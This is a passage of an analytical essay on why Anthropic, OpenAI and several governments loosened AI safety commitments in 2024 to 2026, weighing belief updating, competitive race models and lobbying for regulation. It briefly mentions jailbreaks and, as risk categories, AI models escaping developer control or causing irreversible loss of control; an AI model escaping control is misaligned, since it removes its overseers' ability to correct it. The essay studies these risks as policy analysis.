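Other panels have the same limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, too late to record what experts believed before the promises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the whole subject had been overblown. In late 2025, the 272 experts in the study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low (for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses). They judged that only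 five risks would still exceed 10 per cent with pragmatic precautions in place, so they didn't think precautions were futile either.

For Anthropic's decisions, Dario Amodei's beliefs matter more than those of the average researcher. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists his estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome as 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei gave that range in 2023, and in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent. Such figures are not strong evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anybody who gives a probability like that is "just making a wild guess". But Amodei's public estimate has not fallen, so Anthropic has not publicly concluded that the danger is smaller.

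After the promises had gone, opinion moved further towards alarm. By September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported. The same month, a majority of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. (The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported that survey.)

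Support for slowing down seems to have grown as well. In December 2024, 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents preferred faster progress and 34 per cent preferred slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The samples and questions differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

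### What the companies' tests found

Official assessments changed less than the surveys. The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence that independent experts write for governments. Its January 2025 edition described a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, and the 2026 edition reached the same conclusion about the systems of its day. However, the 2026 edition also noted that several developers had added safeguards during 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

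Anthropic was one of those developers. It had been able to rule out that danger for every model before Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 it could not do so for Opus 4, so it activated its level-3 protections. On 17 July, OpenAI treated a system as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework for the first time. The system was ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The rating is meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, and called the decision a precaution.

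OpenAI added its escape clause three months before the "High" rating, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it. If the companies' beliefs about the danger changed at all in those months, they came to see it as greater. Loosening the rules was still consistent with that belief, because each company thought its new safeguards made its model acceptable to release despite the greater danger. But neither company announced that it had learned the risk was lower.

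Published estimates of the danger mostly rose or stayed the same while actors were relaxing their promises, and the expected arrival of human-level AI moved earlier. For the people and companies closest to frontier AI, there is therefore little support for the top two rows of the table. If beliefs explain the relaxations, they must be the beliefs in the bottom two rows.

### What Anthropic learned about its higher standards

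Holden Karnofsky helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision primarily as learning from design flaws. He does not claim that the danger had shrunk. He did not think that catastrophic risk from existing systems was high, but this view was not new, and the outlook for regulation was already poor.

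The main flaw was that the higher standards could not be met in time. The old policy, as people generally understood it, required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers once its models reached certain abilities, and its leadership saw a reasonable probability that they would do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection that quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect was the same. The shorter timeline made the problem worse, because with ten years to prepare, the company might have built the security without a long halt.

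His outside evidence is a study in which the research organisation RAND wrote that the highest of its five security levels was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The study supports him only in part. Williams and Freund identify the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations for the whole industry as level 4, one below the highest. RAND also published the study in May 2024, so Anthropic could have known most of this when it reissued its promise that October.

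Karnofsky says he did know some of it. When he first promoted these policies, he already thought that security against states was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He went along with the requirement because he thought companies would surely push back on anything unachievable, it might prove achievable after all, and agreeing that it was desirable seemed a good start. If AI came quickly and regulation didn't, he thought they would "figure something out". If someone had asked him in 2023 what a company should do in that situation, he would presumably have said that it should not pause alone. His preferences may therefore have been stable throughout, and he had foreseen the event that changed the policy.

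Some readers dispute that Karnofsky was so consistent. One commenter on the copy of his post on the forum LessWrong pointed to his earlier report supporting "if-then commitments", and recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

Anthropic's policy might have changed because Karnofsky's influence grew, whatever he believed in 2023. He had been pressing for the revision for about a year, and he writes that unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. In that case, the policy could have changed without anyone at the company learning anything. Anthropic's statement that it had "learned a great deal" is consistent with either this explanation or real discoveries.

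The work on level 3 did lead to several real discoveries, though. Anthropic set out to make its models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) on questions about chemical and biological weapons. This proved ambitious but achievable, and Karnofsky doubts the company would have managed it without the policy. The lesson on security was less encouraging. Some staff thought level 3 meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic could probably have met that version without some of its most laborious controls.

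Karnofsky's account bears on the change of May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its standard to cover sophisticated insiders. If the stricter reading could not be met, the engineers had learned that a safeguard was harder to build than they thought, and keeping the old wording might have delayed the model. Karnofsky also worries that concentrating on theft of the weights drew effort away from ordinary security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. That is a reason to change the standard even for someone willing to accept the burden of meeting it.

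He learned as well that slowing would achieve less than he had hoped. The idea in 2023 was that tests would show when a model became dangerous, and that a company stopping at that point would get the attention of governments. But nine months after activating level 3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, only an inability to show that it was low. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. A company that paused there would, he thinks, mostly look as if it were crying wolf. (He adds that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity, which belongs with the explanation from competition.)

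This is the strongest version of the argument that beliefs changed. It doesn't require the estimated danger to have fallen, it gives a reason for the timing, and it explains why Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built but gave up the ones it couldn't see how to build. Its weakness is that the difficulty of keeping out a determined state was already known, although the ambiguous test results and the experience of putting level 3 into practice were new.

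### Checking whether beliefs move as they should

Probability theory provides a way to test whether an actor's change of mind was suspiciously convenient without knowing what the evidence was. A Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities correctly as evidence arrives, can never expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. If she expected her estimate of the risk to be lower next year, she would already have a reason to lower it today.

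Suppose a laboratory puts the risk of disaster at 10 per cent and is about to run a test. There is a one-quarter chance that a worrying result will raise the estimate to 25 per cent, and a three-quarters chance that a reassuring one will lower it to 5 per cent. The expected change is ¼ × 15 − ¾ × 5 = 0 points. A careful laboratory will therefore usually end up less worried than it began, as long as the rarer bad news raises its estimate by a correspondingly larger amount. The slowdown that was worth planning but usually worth dropping followed the same pattern.

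Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add a condition on how much beliefs should move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50 per cent and zero when the answer is known. A Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. Someone who keeps changing her mind a lot without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

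| | Probability | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying test (10% to 25%) | ¼ | 0.15² = 0.0225 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |
| Reassuring test (10% to 5%) | ¾ | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Average | | 0.0075 | 0.0825 |

Uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and falls to 0.0825 on average. This reduction of 0.0075 equals the average movement. If the laboratory kept learning until it knew for certain whether the disaster would happen, its total movement would average 0.09.

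A single history of beliefs must be very unusual to fail this test. For a starting estimate of 10 per cent, Augenblick and Rabin show that the total movement in a Bayesian's beliefs exceeds 1.64 no more than 5 per cent of the time. If a laboratory's estimate moved back and forth between 10 and 30 per cent, each move would add 0.04, so it would take 42 moves to reject rationality at the 5 per cent level. They describe these limits as conservative, but a company that changed its mind once would pass even under a much tighter limit.

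A single history, however, can never be rejected for moving too little. Suppose a laboratory expects any real danger to trigger an alarm at some point in ten rounds of testing. Each quiet round lowers its estimate by one point, from 10 per cent to 9 and eventually to zero. The total movement is only 0.001, about a ninetieth of the expected amount, yet a perfect Bayesian would follow exactly this path 90 per cent of the time. In the remaining 10 per cent, an alarm would raise the estimate to 100 per cent. One would expect a gradual fall in the estimate from a company talking itself out of a worry, but it is also the most likely path for an honest company.

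More histories would help if they were independent. By Augenblick and Rabin's general formula, an analyst would need at least 314 independent histories starting at 10 per cent, each followed until the truth was known, before too little movement could count as evidence. Their more practical test works with fewer, but they advise against using it unless total movement reaches at least 3, which would take more than thirty histories at 0.09 each. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, but they get so much of the same news that their beliefs are close to a single history. None of them will learn the truth soon.

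The test also works only for probabilities, not for estimates of quantities such as the year in which human-level AI will arrive or the number of years needed to secure a model. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of revisions to such an estimate could be typical of some Bayesian, because there is no limit on how large a surprise might have been possible. Most of Karnofsky's account is about quantities like these, so the test is least useful for the kind of learning that best fits the record.

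Errors in how people update their beliefs do show up when there is plenty of data. Across nearly 300 geopolitical questions, more than 3,000 forecasters moved their estimates about 20 per cent more than they should have on average. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. A quiet year or an inconclusive test is weak evidence, so it may well have reassured officials and executives more than it should have. That would be an honest mistake and would count as belief updating.

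### Learning what one would like to learn

Motivated reasoning is harder to tell from learning because the person doing it believes the conclusion. Karnofsky is unusually open about the pressures that could encourage it at Anthropic. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or pause on its own. That would have greatly harmed the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

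When a test can't show whether a model is dangerous, a team can ask for one more trial if the result is unwelcome and stop looking if it is welcome. Each decision is defensible, but together they let pressure bias the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin note that an analyst who knows which belief a person would prefer can use a sharper test, by checking whether the person's beliefs move steadily towards it. The preferred belief is easy enough to identify for an AI company, but the check also needs a long record of the company's private estimates, which is not available.

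Motivated reasoning is also more likely to distort a company's view of whether a safeguard is practical than its estimate of the danger. Outsiders publish their own estimates of the danger, so a company that suddenly became relaxed about it would stand out. But only the company knows how much its security would cost, how long the work would take and what else its engineers could be doing. An executive who would rather not pause can keep putting the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and still sincerely conclude that the promised safeguard is impractical.

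Karnofsky treats this pressure as a reason for the change. He argues that admitting danger becomes easier once doing so no longer triggers a pause, and that the company can then state plainly in its new Risk Reports how large the risk is. That seems right about assessments made after February 2026. But the people who judged the higher standards to be out of reach did so while the old policy was in force, so they were under the same pressure.

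## The case that competitors forced the change

A laboratory can be as worried about AI as ever, know exactly how to build its safeguards, and still drop a promise to slow down because its rivals won't slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this reason when they loosened their policies, and several governments gave a version of it.

### The companies' reasons

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic concluded that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, a lone pause could make the world less safe, and it would be a mistake even for a company that could easily afford one.

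Jared Kaplan made the same argument to *TIME*, saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. A week before the new policy appeared, Dario Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported. Semafor noted that Amodei and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

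Anthropic's policy and Kaplan's statement are mostly about the lost benefit of slowing alone, while Amodei was talking about the cost.

OpenAI's reason for its April 2025 escape clause also concerned the benefit of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its revised framework that if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, the risk to the whole world could rise, and OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This is a good argument about misuse, because a refusal from ChatGPT protects few people if anyone can get help with a biological weapon from another company's model. It is a weaker argument about loss of control, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first.

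### DeepSeek and the governments

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later, the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

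American officials already saw AI as a contest. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the Trump administration considered private AI development critical to national security, and that China's industry had been gaining on America's. At the Paris summit, three weeks after R1's release, Vice-President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the same summit that the AI race was far from over. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised simpler rules and said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world.

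Later that month, the *Guardian* reported that British ministers had delayed their AI bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, who had written a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission proposed a pause two months later.

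The British and Europeans were competing mainly for investment rather than to build the most powerful AI first. The EU's duties also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so postponing them does little to help European firms compete with American ones there. It could help European firms that sell mainly in Europe if their rivals earn most of their money elsewhere.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not think R1 had changed the race. In an essay that January, he wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the existing trend. He called for tighter controls on chip exports and did not suggest loosening safety rules. Soon afterwards, he told the podcast *ChinaTalk* that R1 had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons, though he didn't think it was dangerous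 yet. That result made DeepSeek a good example of the careless rival that Anthropic later wrote about.

### When each would slow if the other did

Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to slow down. As in the earlier example, slowing subtracts 6 from a laboratory's payoff and adds 10 if the other laboratory slows too, or 5 if it doesn't. That example left out what a laboratory gains by not slowing when the other does, such as extra customers and influence. The table shows one laboratory's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice.

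| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 − 6 = +4 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Race, if getting ahead is worth 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Race, if getting ahead is worth 6 | +6 | 0 |

If getting ahead is worth 6, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0, although both would prefer the +4 they would get if both slowed. If getting ahead is worth only 2, they are in an assurance game, in which each wants to slow if it is sure the other will, and to race if it isn't.

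In the assurance game, a laboratory's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will slow. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p − (1 − p) and racing is worth 2p, so slowing is better when p is above one third. A laboratory whose confidence falls from 50 to 30 per cent will drop its plan to slow, even if it fears AI exactly as much as before. Slowing is harder to justify with more rivals. If the benefit depends on everyone slowing, and each rival has an independent 70 per cent chance of doing so, a laboratory with one rival should slow. With four rivals, the chance that all of them slow is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so it should race.

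Confidence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. There, somebody has to make racing less attractive, for instance with a penalty of more than 2.

If a laboratory promises "we will slow if you do" in an assurance game, it wants to keep the promise once its rival has slowed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival's slowdown makes racing more profitable, so the laboratory will break the promise unless someone enforces it.

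Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's reasoning suggests an assurance game, at least on Anthropic's side. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that slowing down might be a good idea if the company could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same. But he found that implausible, and added that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official reason, which was a collective action problem. They could both be right if Anthropic would slow down if everyone else did, but at least one rival would race regardless. In that case, reassurance among the willing companies would not be enough.

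In July 2026, AI company staff argued in a letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). Laboratories that cannot check on each other may race even if all of them would rather slow down. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its current promises about competitors. It warned in version 3.0 that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions of those promises apply. But the letter's signatories do not set their companies' strategies, and they may be keener to slow down than the people who do.

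### What a lead can buy

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI is safe. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If its AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is that team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. If the AI causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

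When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's lead determines how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead, e is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 0.3 chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it overtakes. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, the follower no longer gains by overtaking. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e still at 0.5, a lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.5 would let the leader take every precaution.

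Greater enmity lowers safety. If losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, enmity (e) is 1, and a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Politicians who call a Chinese victory in AI a catastrophe are describing the conditions under which the model predicts the least caution.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding more teams can increase the danger, as can giving them more information about capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't work out exactly how much safety to give up. This finding doesn't count against letting laboratories verify each other's slowdowns, which requires information about conduct rather than capabilities, though an inspector might learn about both.

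The model treats AI as one contest with one winner, whereas real laboratories compete again every few months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is closer to their position. In its model, a follower six months behind overtakes the leader if the leader pauses alone for more than about 12 months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view, in November 2026, that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Karnofsky thought meeting the old policy's higher security standard might require a pause of years. If both men are right, the pause Anthropic had promised was longer than any lead it could expect to have.

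Some evidence supports the prediction that a larger lead brings more restraint. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models for dangers, compared with about six months for GPT-4, which it prepared when no other company was close. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. The blog Tech Trenches dates the delay to February to June 2026 and quotes Amodei as saying that it probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So Anthropic began holding back a strong model while it was ahead, in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause.

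Both examples have other explanations. OpenAI may have needed more time for GPT-4 because the testing was new, and Anthropic may have held back Mythos because of how dangerous it thought the model was. Holding back a finished model is also easier than stopping training, since the company can use the model internally while it waits.

### Do relaxations follow rivals' advances?

If rivals forced the changes, relaxations should come soon after rivals pull ahead. The table compares the dates of the main relaxations with the release of DeepSeek's R1 or a prominent release by a direct competitor.

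| Relaxation | Rival's advance | Time between them | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its escape clause, 15 October 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 33 days | Anthropic did not mention o1 |
| Trump revokes the American order, 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | None | His party had promised this in 2024 |
| OpenAI adds its escape clause, 15 April 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | 85 days | OpenAI named no rival |
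| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 14 May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, 16 April 2025 | 28 days | Anthropic's stated reason had nothing to do with rivals |
| The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk duties, 19 November 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | About 10 months | The Commission cited late standards |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, 24 February 2026 | None cited | – | Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" |

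The short gaps between competitors' launches and Anthropic's decisions are weak evidence of competitive pressure, because strong models came out so often. Between R1 in January 2025 and o3 in April, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI released at least five other prominent models (o3-mini, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4), and no gap between successive releases exceeded 26 days. Any decision Anthropic made in that period would have come less than a month after a competitor's launch. If a day chosen at random has a 90 per cent chance of falling within a month of a launch, five unrelated decisions would all do so 59 per cent of the time.

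DeepSeek's R1 is a better test because it was unusual. It clearly made OpenAI hurry, as Altman admitted, and OpenAI adopted its clause within three months. But Anthropic had adopted a similar, looser clause three months before R1, and Britain's bill was already missing from the government's list in July 2024. DeepSeek can therefore explain at most one of the company relaxations in the table, and only the timing links it to that one.

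The February 2026 change is the most important case, and Anthropic did not present it as a reaction to something a competitor had done. Anthropic was preparing for a future in which it might have to pause while others carried on. That is still race pressure, because a company can respond sensibly to what it expects its rivals to do. But the timing is much harder to test, because a forecast can change on any day and outsiders have no record of when Anthropic's did.

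The prediction about conditional promises was also still untested by then. Anthropic's rivals had not met the conditions in its new policy, and OpenAI had not announced that it was using its clause.

### An old problem and a new excuse

A company can always use its competitors as an excuse. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* calls the argument in version 3.0 "a spurious justification" and asks why Anthropic's inability to control its competitors should stop it from trying to lead by example. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, but they think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act on the collective problem. In the assurance game, this would mean raising each player's confidence that the others will slow. Karnofsky's worry about crying wolf is the obvious objection to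 such a pause.

NDTV and Futurism also noted that Anthropic was under pressure from the Pentagon that week. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given the company until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models or lose a government contract worth up to $200 million. This pressure probably doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up its pledge, because the dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Karnofsky had been pressing for the new policy for about a year. The change also didn't end the dispute, since the administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon that same month.

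A harder objection is that Anthropic could have foreseen all of this in 2023. By Amodei's account, as retold by Futurism, he had already decided in the summer of 2022 not to release a powerful model because he worried about the risks, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The people who designed these policies also discussed the problem openly. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and in its first post about it, in 2023, METR asked what would happen if cautious companies slowed down but "others rush forward".

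A laboratory can foresee a danger without expecting it, so its foresight doesn't refute the race explanation. In the assurance game, a laboratory that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival slowing can sincerely plan to slow, then abandon the plan when its estimate falls to 30 per cent. Anthropic had hoped for government coordination that never came.

The timing of the change is harder to explain by competition. According to Karnofsky, the poor prospects for regulation were already known, and Anthropic cited no new conduct by a competitor. But the promise was now closer to taking effect. A company that raises a long-standing objection to a promise just as the promise becomes burdensome looks present-biased, though it may also have been busy and put off rewriting the policy until the problem became pressing.

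### The lobbying test

Williams and Freund propose a more useful check. If Anthropic believes it can't slow down because others won't, it should press for rules that bind everyone. The payoff table supports this, since a laboratory in either the prisoner's dilemma or the assurance game gets +4 if both slow and 0 if both race. It should therefore welcome a law that makes both slow, whereas a laboratory that uses competition as an excuse has no reason to want one.

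Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because supporting a bill that has no chance of becoming law is easy, and an established company may want regulation that smaller competitors can't afford. But a company can also oppose a particular law because it distrusts the officials who would enforce it. The content of the law matters more than whether a company says it favours regulation.

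OpenAI's public position on regulation changed sharply between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for the most powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also says OpenAI openly advocated licensing that year. In 2024, the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and a way to shut models down, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025, 23 days after OpenAI published its escape clause, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous".

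OpenAI appears to have failed the test. It made its safeguards depend on what competitors did, then argued against the kind of rule that would have held American competitors to the same standard. Its best defence is that it was thinking of a Chinese rival, which is consistent with its statement to the White House in March. An American licence wouldn't have slowed DeepSeek, so OpenAI would have been closer to slowing down alone than jointly. But the clause covers any frontier developer, including American ones whose conduct a licence could have controlled.

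OpenAI has since moved back towards regulation. On 2 June 2026 it published a proposal for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal provision by provision. In September, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately to act. This shows that OpenAI's view of regulation can change in either direction within a couple of years, so its 2025 testimony is a poor guide to its settled preferences.

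Anthropic did better in 2025, when supporting regulation had political consequences. It lobbied Congress against a ban on state AI laws, which angered officials in the White House, according to Albergotti. Amodei also attacked the ban in the *New York Times*. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he asked instead for a national transparency standard, which would require developers to publish how they tested their models and reduced the risks. This would do little for a company that cannot pause because its rivals won't, since those rivals would only have to describe what they are doing.

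Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises this approach of starting with transparency and adding binding rules later. California took nearly three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass a fairly light transparency law, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. By June 2026 Anthropic had come to agree with part of this criticism. It wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic proposed.

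In October 2026, *Politico* reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and the company confirmed it. The bill would require frontier developers to test their strongest models, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. These duties would apply to competitors as well as Anthropic, as the company's argument about competition requires.

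The power to stop a model is much weaker. Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

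This arrangement reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's own recommendations. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that developers of highly capable models should have to make a strong argument that their systems are safe, and that third parties should judge whether it is good enough. Under the draft bill, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous. In Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show either, the bill would let every developer proceed even though the recommendations would hold them all back.

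The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic seemed to fear the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. He also pointed out that the draft was no stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill already before the House of Representatives.

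Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had offered. He agreed that it gave regulators less power than the FRONTIER Act to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency. But those are the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, because the administration had barred it from the Pentagon and, in June, had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

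Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law, and he promised to revise the part on state laws, according to the statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Even if the ideas were new as legislation, Anthropic had blamed the lack of collective action for its own retreat eight months earlier. It had also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

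At the end of November, Amodei finally asked for the law that the race explanation predicts, in the same essay that announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. WPXI quotes him calling on the government to block the "training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, but it would bind every frontier developer. Tech Trenches objects that he named no bill, sponsor or committee. The October draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic was willing to press for at the time, because it was specific enough for Congress to pass.

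## The case that the promises were never firm

When a company blames its competitors for a promise it dropped, a sceptic can reply that the company never meant to keep the promise. That reply can mean three things. The company may have planned from the start to break its word. It may have had no settled intention, because nobody inside had worked out what keeping the promise would require. Or it may have made a conditional promise that listeners took to be unconditional.

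A company that relaxed its commitment under pressure from rivals may never have made a firm one. If the promise always depended on what rivals did, the company could give way to them as planned and still have misled people about how firm the promise was.

### When an announcement can inform

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that an announcement can inform people even if it costs nothing to make, provided that speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. Suppose regulators want to trust a laboratory exactly as much as its resolve to slow down deserves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the laboratory knows its own resolve, every level of resolve is equally likely, and the laboratory wants 0.1 more trust than it deserves. (Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the trust given and the trust it wants.)

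Regulators can't take exact claims at face value, because laboratories want more trust than their resolve warrants. A laboratory with a resolve of 0.5, for example, would claim 0.6. Regulators can still learn from vague claims. If laboratories can call their resolve only "weak" or "strong", regulators can respond with trust of 0.15 to the first and 0.65 to the second. A laboratory will then honestly choose "weak" if its resolve is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above 0.3. At exactly 0.3, it wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Regulators learn less from these claims as the gap grows between the trust laboratories want and the trust regulators want to give them, and they learn nothing once that gap reaches 0.25.

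Promises to slow down probably reveal little about whether a laboratory intends to keep them, because it wants recruits, customers and regulators to trust it either way. Rivals should be just as doubtful. In the assurance game, a laboratory that intends to race gets +2 if its rival slows and 0 if its rival races, so it also wants the rival to believe in a joint slowdown.

People have better reason to believe a promise if making or breaking it would hurt someone who was bluffing. In a 1997 paper on threats between states, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments can make their threats credible in this way. A government sinks costs when it spends something it can't get back, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it publicly stakes its reputation, and is harmed only if it backs down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method. They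 do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

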